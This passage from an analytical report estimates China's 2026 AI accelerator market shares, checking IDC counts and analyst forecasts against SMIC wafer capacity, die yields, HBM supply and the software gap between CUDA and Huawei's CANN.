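The two middle rows are the most plausible. The last row conflicts with IDC's data if the newspaper that saw the data is right that Moore Threads was the only one of the five to ship 50,000 or more. The other four would then have shipped fewer than 200,000 combined and Moore Threads no more than 70,000, so the group's total would be below 270,000.

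IDC counts GPUs separately from other accelerators, which allows a second check. Chinese makers shipped around 270,000 GPUs, or about 210,000 without Hygon's roughly 60,000. The younger companies, excluding Enflame, earned 5.24 billion yuan. At 25,000 to 30,000 yuan per card, that implies 175,000 to 210,000 GPUs, which agrees fairly well with the shipment figure, even though IDC and the companies compiled their data separately.

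The five newcomers thus account for 11 to 13 of the 19 percentage points, and foreign suppliers for about two. Either the remaining four to six points, or 85,000 to 130,000 accelerators, came from companies such as Sunrise and Tsingmicro, or the estimate of a 64% Chinese share is slightly too high.

Bernstein's forecast does much worse than IDC's count on this test. It put 2026 sales for all the vendors it did not name at about $1.1 billion. The five companies have already reported revenue of 10.6 billion yuan ($1.6 billion), without any third-quarter figures from Biren or Iluvatar CoreX. If the other three match their third-quarter revenue in the fourth quarter, and these two match their first-half revenue in the second half, the five will take in about $2.6 billion for the year. Even allowing for the consumer cards and servers in that total, they would have close to 10% of Bernstein's market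 by value, about as much as Cambricon.

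## Manufacturing, memory and software limits

ByteDance turned to Iluvatar CoreX because Huawei could not deliver and Cambricon had only just resumed supply, according to an unnamed industry source quoted in 钛媒体's *华为43%，寒武11%*. Such an order raises Iluvatar CoreX's market share but does not show that ByteDance prefers its chips. Buyers' preferences still matter, and Fortune reported that Nvidia's products remained popular with Chinese companies in 2026 even as its share fell. But because Huawei cannot meet demand even in China, a vendor's share depends heavily on how many chips it can get made.

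### From wafers to working dies

SMIC is China's only foundry for 7-nanometre-class chips, according to *SMIC posts record $3B quarter and hikes wafer prices* (James, 2026). In September 2025 the research firm SemiAnalysis estimated that SMIC's monthly capacity at 7 nanometres or better would be 45,000 wafers (the silicon discs that hold the dies) by the end of 2025, 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027 (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025, *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*).

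SMIC's results contain little information about these production lines. James reported that SMIC ran at 93.7% of capacity in the second quarter of 2026, but that figure appears to cover all its factories. SMIC had record revenue in the third quarter. In *SMIC’s Q3 net profit more than doubles as domestic chip substitution accelerates*, Ma (2026) quotes SMIC's co-chief executive on strong demand for AI-related chips, but the executive's examples are power, memory and controller chips, not accelerators.

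US export controls keep the most advanced lithography machines, which print circuits onto wafers, out of China. SMIC therefore has to print its finest patterns in several passes on older machines, which is slower and more error-prone. Its newest process in volume production, N+3, fits 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, about half as many as the TSMC process for Nvidia's next generation of chips, according to Epoch AI. *Huawei Kirin 9030 shows SMIC's 7nm gains and ongoing efficiency gap* (Lee, 2026) reports that a teardown of a Huawei phone chip made on N+3 found progress in density but a significant efficiency gap with foreign chips.

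Lower density means that a chip needs more silicon to do the same work, and large dies are more likely to contain a defect. If defects fall randomly across the wafer, the yield, or fraction of dies that work, is:

> Yield = e^(−die area × defects per unit of area)

Huawei's Ascend 910C, its main chip of 2025, has two dies of about 665 square millimetres each. It was succeeded by the 950, whose two dies are about 400 square millimetres each. At an assumed 0.1 defects per square centimetre, 51% of the larger dies would work and 67% of the smaller ones. The assumed rate is based on an unsourced report by 钛媒体 that SMIC's yield in 2025 was just over 50%. Epoch AI thinks the higher yield is probably why Huawei shrank the dies.

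### Memory and packaging

Three foreign companies, SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, dominate HBM supply. The United States tightened controls on advanced HBM sales to China in December 2024, and Chinese chipmakers have increasingly bought it through unofficial channels, where it can cost several times more, according to Reuters' *China’s CXMT to start advanced AI memory production despite poor yields* (2026). Huawei, Cambricon, MetaX and Iluvatar CoreX raised their prices by 20% to 50% as memory costs made it harder to increase output.

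The main Chinese alternative is CXMT, the country's largest maker of ordinary computer memory. People familiar with its plans told Reuters in late October that it would begin limited production of HBM3E, an advanced type of HBM, within two months. 20% to 30% of its output was usable, compared with about 70% at SK Hynix. In tests, CXMT's product performed more like SK Hynix's previous generation.

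The Information's *China’s CXMT Makes Breakthrough in Advanced Memory Chips* had reported that CXMT was already making HBM3E in small quantities. The two accounts are compatible if those chips were the samples that Reuters says CXMT sent to several chip designers. *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM* (Downing, 2026) reported that there was still no Chinese company making HBM in volume on 25 November. CXMT's HBM3E can hardly have affected market shares in 2026.

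A packaging company then mounts the dies and the HBM side by side on an interposer, a silicon base with thousands of fine connections. A mistake at this stage can ruin both working dies and scarce memory. Packaging will matter more over the next two years, because Huawei plans to quadruple performance per chip by 2028 and Epoch AI expects most of that gain to come from larger dies or more dies per package.

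### A worked example

Suppose SMIC devotes 10,000 wafers a month, a sixth of its estimated 2026 capacity, to a chip like the 910C. A standard 300-millimetre wafer fits about 80 dies of that size. Patel and colleagues calculated that 13 million stacks of HBM would be enough for 1.6 million 910Cs, or about eight stacks each. They expected CXMT to make around two million stacks in 2026. In the table's scenario, the chipmaker gets all of CXMT's stacks and no others, and 90% of packages work.

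| Step | Calculation | Result for one year |
|---|---|---|
| Wafers | 10,000 × 12 | 120,000 |
| Dies | × 80 | 9.6 million |
| Working dies | × 51% | 4.9 million |
| Chips these could make | ÷ 2 | 2.4 million |
| Chips with enough HBM | 2 million stacks ÷ 8 | 250,000 |
| Usable accelerators | × 90% | 225,000 |

In the example, limited memory supply cuts possible output by nine tenths. With unlimited HBM, the same wafers would produce 2.2 million accelerators. About 1,000 wafers a month would use up all the available HBM. Even at a 20% die yield, the rate reported for Cambricon's newest chips, the wafers would provide enough working dies for 960,000 chips, almost four times as many as the memory allows.

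### Who gets SMIC's wafers

Several analysts nevertheless consider SMIC's limited capacity the main obstacle. *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity* (Liang and Li, 2026) calls it a more immediate constraint than chip design. TrendForce's *Cambricon Remains China's Top AI Chip Startup* (2025) warns that competition for SMIC's N+2 process could sharply limit Cambricon's planned increase in output.

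Both views can be right, because China can have enough wafers overall while some companies still go short. SMIC's advanced lines also make phone processors, which Patel and colleagues say were the better business in 2025 because small dies yield better. Tom's Hardware pointed out that SMIC could give Cambricon more wafers only by rebalancing its commitments to Huawei and other important customers. A small company that has found memory through unofficial channels may still be unable to get wafers.

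钛媒体 gives the only detailed account of the allocation. It puts Huawei's share of N+2 capacity at 43%, Cambricon's at 9% to 11% and T-Head's at 5% to 8%, and says that priority goes to companies with strategic importance, state shareholders or local government support. This is plausible, but the column gives no source for the percentages, and its numbers conflict. It says Huawei gets 15,000 of 70,000 wafers a month, which is 21%. Huawei's 43% would be correct if the total were 35,000, and so would Cambricon's 9% to 11%, given its reported 3,000 to 4,000 wafers. Elsewhere the column puts Cambricon's share at 14%.

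The column also estimates that SMIC can supply 2.6 million AI chips a year against demand for 4.2 million. Even at 35,000 wafers a month, that is only about six chips per wafer, compared with 18 in the worked example. For the estimate to hold, most of the wafers would have to go to other products, or yields would have to be far below the column's figure. The estimated shortfall of 1.6 million chips is therefore weak evidence of a wafer shortage.

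Chipmakers could avoid the queue by using foreign foundries, but few of these companies can openly do so for advanced accelerators. Cambricon, Hygon, Moore Threads and Biren are on the US Entity List. T-Head has moved orders from TSMC back to China, according to 钛媒体. Kunlunxin, the clearest exception, had relied mainly on Samsung's foundry and was moving production to SMIC, according to the column, which cites The Information.

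Kunlunxin may therefore have shipped many Samsung-made chips in the first half of 2026 without competing with Huawei for wafers. But 钛媒体 says its dependence on Samsung kept it off a government list of secure and reliable AI chips in May. Moving to SMIC should help Kunlunxin win state customers, but it would then have to compete with Huawei for wafers.

### Stocks of foreign dies and memory

According to Patel and colleagues, Huawei obtained more than 2.9 million Ascend dies from TSMC in violation of export controls, enough for about 1.45 million two-die chips. Chinese buyers also stockpiled 13 million stacks of foreign HBM. Samsung delivered seven million of them in the month between the announcement and enforcement of the December 2024 controls.

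Patel and colleagues expected Huawei to run out of TSMC dies by about the middle of 2026 and China to run short of foreign HBM by the end of 2025. They forecast that without more foreign memory, Huawei would make about 300,000 Ascends in 2026, and Nvidia and AMD would face practically no competition in China. But Huawei shipped 572,000 accelerators in the first half of the year, according to IDC. Epoch AI's estimate of where Huawei gets its memory suggests how it avoided the predicted fall in production.

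| Huawei chip | Source of memory | Estimated production in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | Slower memory, not true HBM | 750,000 |
| Ascend 910C | Old Samsung stock and HBM smuggled in 2025 | 430,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | HBM from CXMT and another Chinese maker, XMC | 240,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Smuggled HBM | 80,000 |

Half of the 1.5 million chips avoid the shortage by using memory closer to LPDDR, a cheaper type that CXMT already makes in large volumes. Epoch AI infers this from the 950PR's low memory speed and from a purported photograph showing the memory too far from the dies to be HBM. However, Reuters, as cited by 虎嗅网, attributed the 950PR's price rise to more expensive HBM. Huawei presents its own memory as HBM, so the disagreement may be partly about what counts as HBM.

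Huawei's 2026 shipments will probably be below 1.5 million, because Xu expected few 950DT systems before the end of the year. Without the 950DT, Epoch AI's total falls to 1.18 million, close to twice Huawei's first-half shipments.

Huawei's stock of TSMC dies has also eased the pressure on its rivals, because it reduces the number of wafers Huawei needs from SMIC. Replacing all the dies in 430,000 910Cs would take about 1,750 SMIC wafers a month, roughly half of what 钛媒体 says Cambricon receives. Epoch AI assumes that Huawei will use up its foreign stocks in 2026, so the extra demand would begin in 2027. But Patel and colleagues expected Huawei's own new factories to free capacity at SMIC for companies such as Cambricon.

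The other Chinese makers' memory supply is harder to trace. They shipped about 713,000 accelerators in the first half of 2026. If each had carried four stacks of HBM, they would have needed 2.9 million stacks, more than CXMT was expected to make all year. They must have relied on old stocks and unofficial purchases, or sold many cards without HBM. Cheap cards without HBM would also fit the low average prices that IDC's count implies.

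### Forecasts of Chinese supply

In April 2026, DIGITIMES forecast that shipments of high-end Chinese accelerators would rise 136% to 2.123 million. It expected Chinese vendors to reach only about 13% of the world market, and it named low yields, unstable HBM supply and CUDA as constraints.

TrendForce's *China's Aggressive Push for High-End AI Chip Autonomy* (2026), published on 10 August, limits its 90% forecast for Chinese suppliers to high-end AI chips. TrendForce based the forecast on government support, improving Chinese production and doubts about whether H200s would enter China. Tom's Hardware's report on the forecast added a table of 2025 shipments labelled as TrendForce data, but the figures match IDC's count. Readers could easily take the 90% as a continuation of the series in that table, in which Chinese vendors had 41%.

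IDC counted about 1.285 million accelerators of all kinds shipped by Chinese makers in the first half, while DIGITIMES's forecast averages 1.06 million high-end ones per half-year. Both figures can be right if about a sixth of the accelerators IDC counted were not high-end, or if high-end production rises later in the year.

TrendForce expected shipments of high-end Chinese chips to rise by more than 83% in 2026, far less than DIGITIMES's 136%. The table applies both rates to the 1.65 million Chinese accelerators that IDC counted for 2025.

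| Growth in 2026 | Chinese shipments for the year | Needed in the second half | Change from the first half |
|---|---|---|---|
| 83% | 3.02 million | 1.73 million | +35% |
| 136% | 3.89 million | 2.61 million | +103% |

High-end shipments could grow faster than the total, so neither forecast requires these volumes, but a doubling in six months looks unachievable with so little new memory available. A 35% increase is more plausible, particularly if more vendors follow Huawei in using slower memory.

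TrendForce's 90% is also well above the 64% that Chinese makers had in IDC's first-half count, but different Nvidia figures could explain nearly all of the gap. Replacing the 678,000 Nvidia accelerators in IDC's count with the 100,000 implied by Bernstein's sales forecast raises the Chinese share to 90%. TrendForce may have left out most of the unofficial imports and cheaper Nvidia cards that IDC seems to include. The matching percentages don't prove this, because a count limited to high-end accelerators would also exclude some Chinese cards.

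Chinese companies could hold 90% of the market without making enough chips. If Nvidia sold nothing in China, Chinese companies would have nearly the whole market, however few accelerators they produced.

### Inference before training

Chinese chips gained ground first in inference, partly because inference is less demanding on software than training. A chipmaker can adapt a finished model once for all its customers, and poorly tuned code makes the answers slower or more expensive but not necessarily wrong. Training a leading model uses tens of thousands of chips for weeks. Researchers keep changing the code, and chips sit idle whenever they wait for data from other chips. Developers have spent years solving these problems on Nvidia hardware, and Epoch AI considers CANN, Huawei's equivalent of Nvidia's CUDA software, far less mature.

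The memory shortage pushes Chinese makers in the same direction. During inference, a chip first processes the user's prompt (prefill) and then generates the answer (decode). Prefill requires many calculations per byte read from memory, so slow memory limits it less. Huawei designed the 950PR for prefill and can sell it without using scarce HBM. The company saves its HBM for the 950DT, which is also meant for training.

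Even the 950DT is far behind Nvidia's best chips in raw speed. On paper, Nvidia's B300 does 6.75 times as many calculations per second in FP4, but it moves data to and from memory only twice as fast. Epoch AI assumed prices of $20,000 for the 950DT and $40,000 for the B300. At those prices, the two chips offer equal memory speed per dollar, which would make the Huawei chip competitive for decode. But Reuters' sources, as cited by 虎嗅网, quoted more than 250,000 yuan (about $37,500) for the 950DT. At that price, it offers only about half as much memory speed per dollar as the B300, although Chinese buyers cannot officially buy the B300.

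Evidence from training runs still favours Nvidia. In September 2025 Patel and colleagues reported that using Huawei chips had delayed training of DeepSeek's next model. Nvidia still led in training the most advanced models in July 2026, according to Li. Baidu's training of a version of ERNIE 5.1 on an all-Chinese cluster shows that large training runs are possible without Nvidia, though they may be slower or more expensive.

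Huawei's chip-design arm, HiSilicon, says developers trained models mainly with PyTorch on top of CUDA two years ago, but changes in model design over the past 18 months have made them less dependent on CUDA's special features, ServerNews reported. HiSilicon also says leading AI laboratories now consider CUDA less important. DeepSeek has worked with Huawei's chips for more than a year and recently released tools to help other developers use them.

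HiSilicon has an obvious interest in this argument and gives no figures on how much training has moved. The faster adaptation of new Chinese models in 2026 supports the argument for inference. DeepSeek's tools are better evidence for a wider shift, because an outside developer made the effort to build them, but they also suggest that using Ascend chips still takes extra work. IDC's published figures do not separate training from inference, so they cannot settle the question.

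Any weakening of CUDA may help Huawei more than the smaller makers. DeepSeek wrote its tools for Huawei's Ascend chips. Huawei has also said it will spend 15 billion yuan a year for five years on open-source computing and its developer community, according to ComSoc Techblog's *Huawei to Double Output of Ascend AI chips in 2026*. Not all of that will go into AI software, but one year's budget is more than five times the total Cambricon had spent on its data-centre software platform by June 2026.
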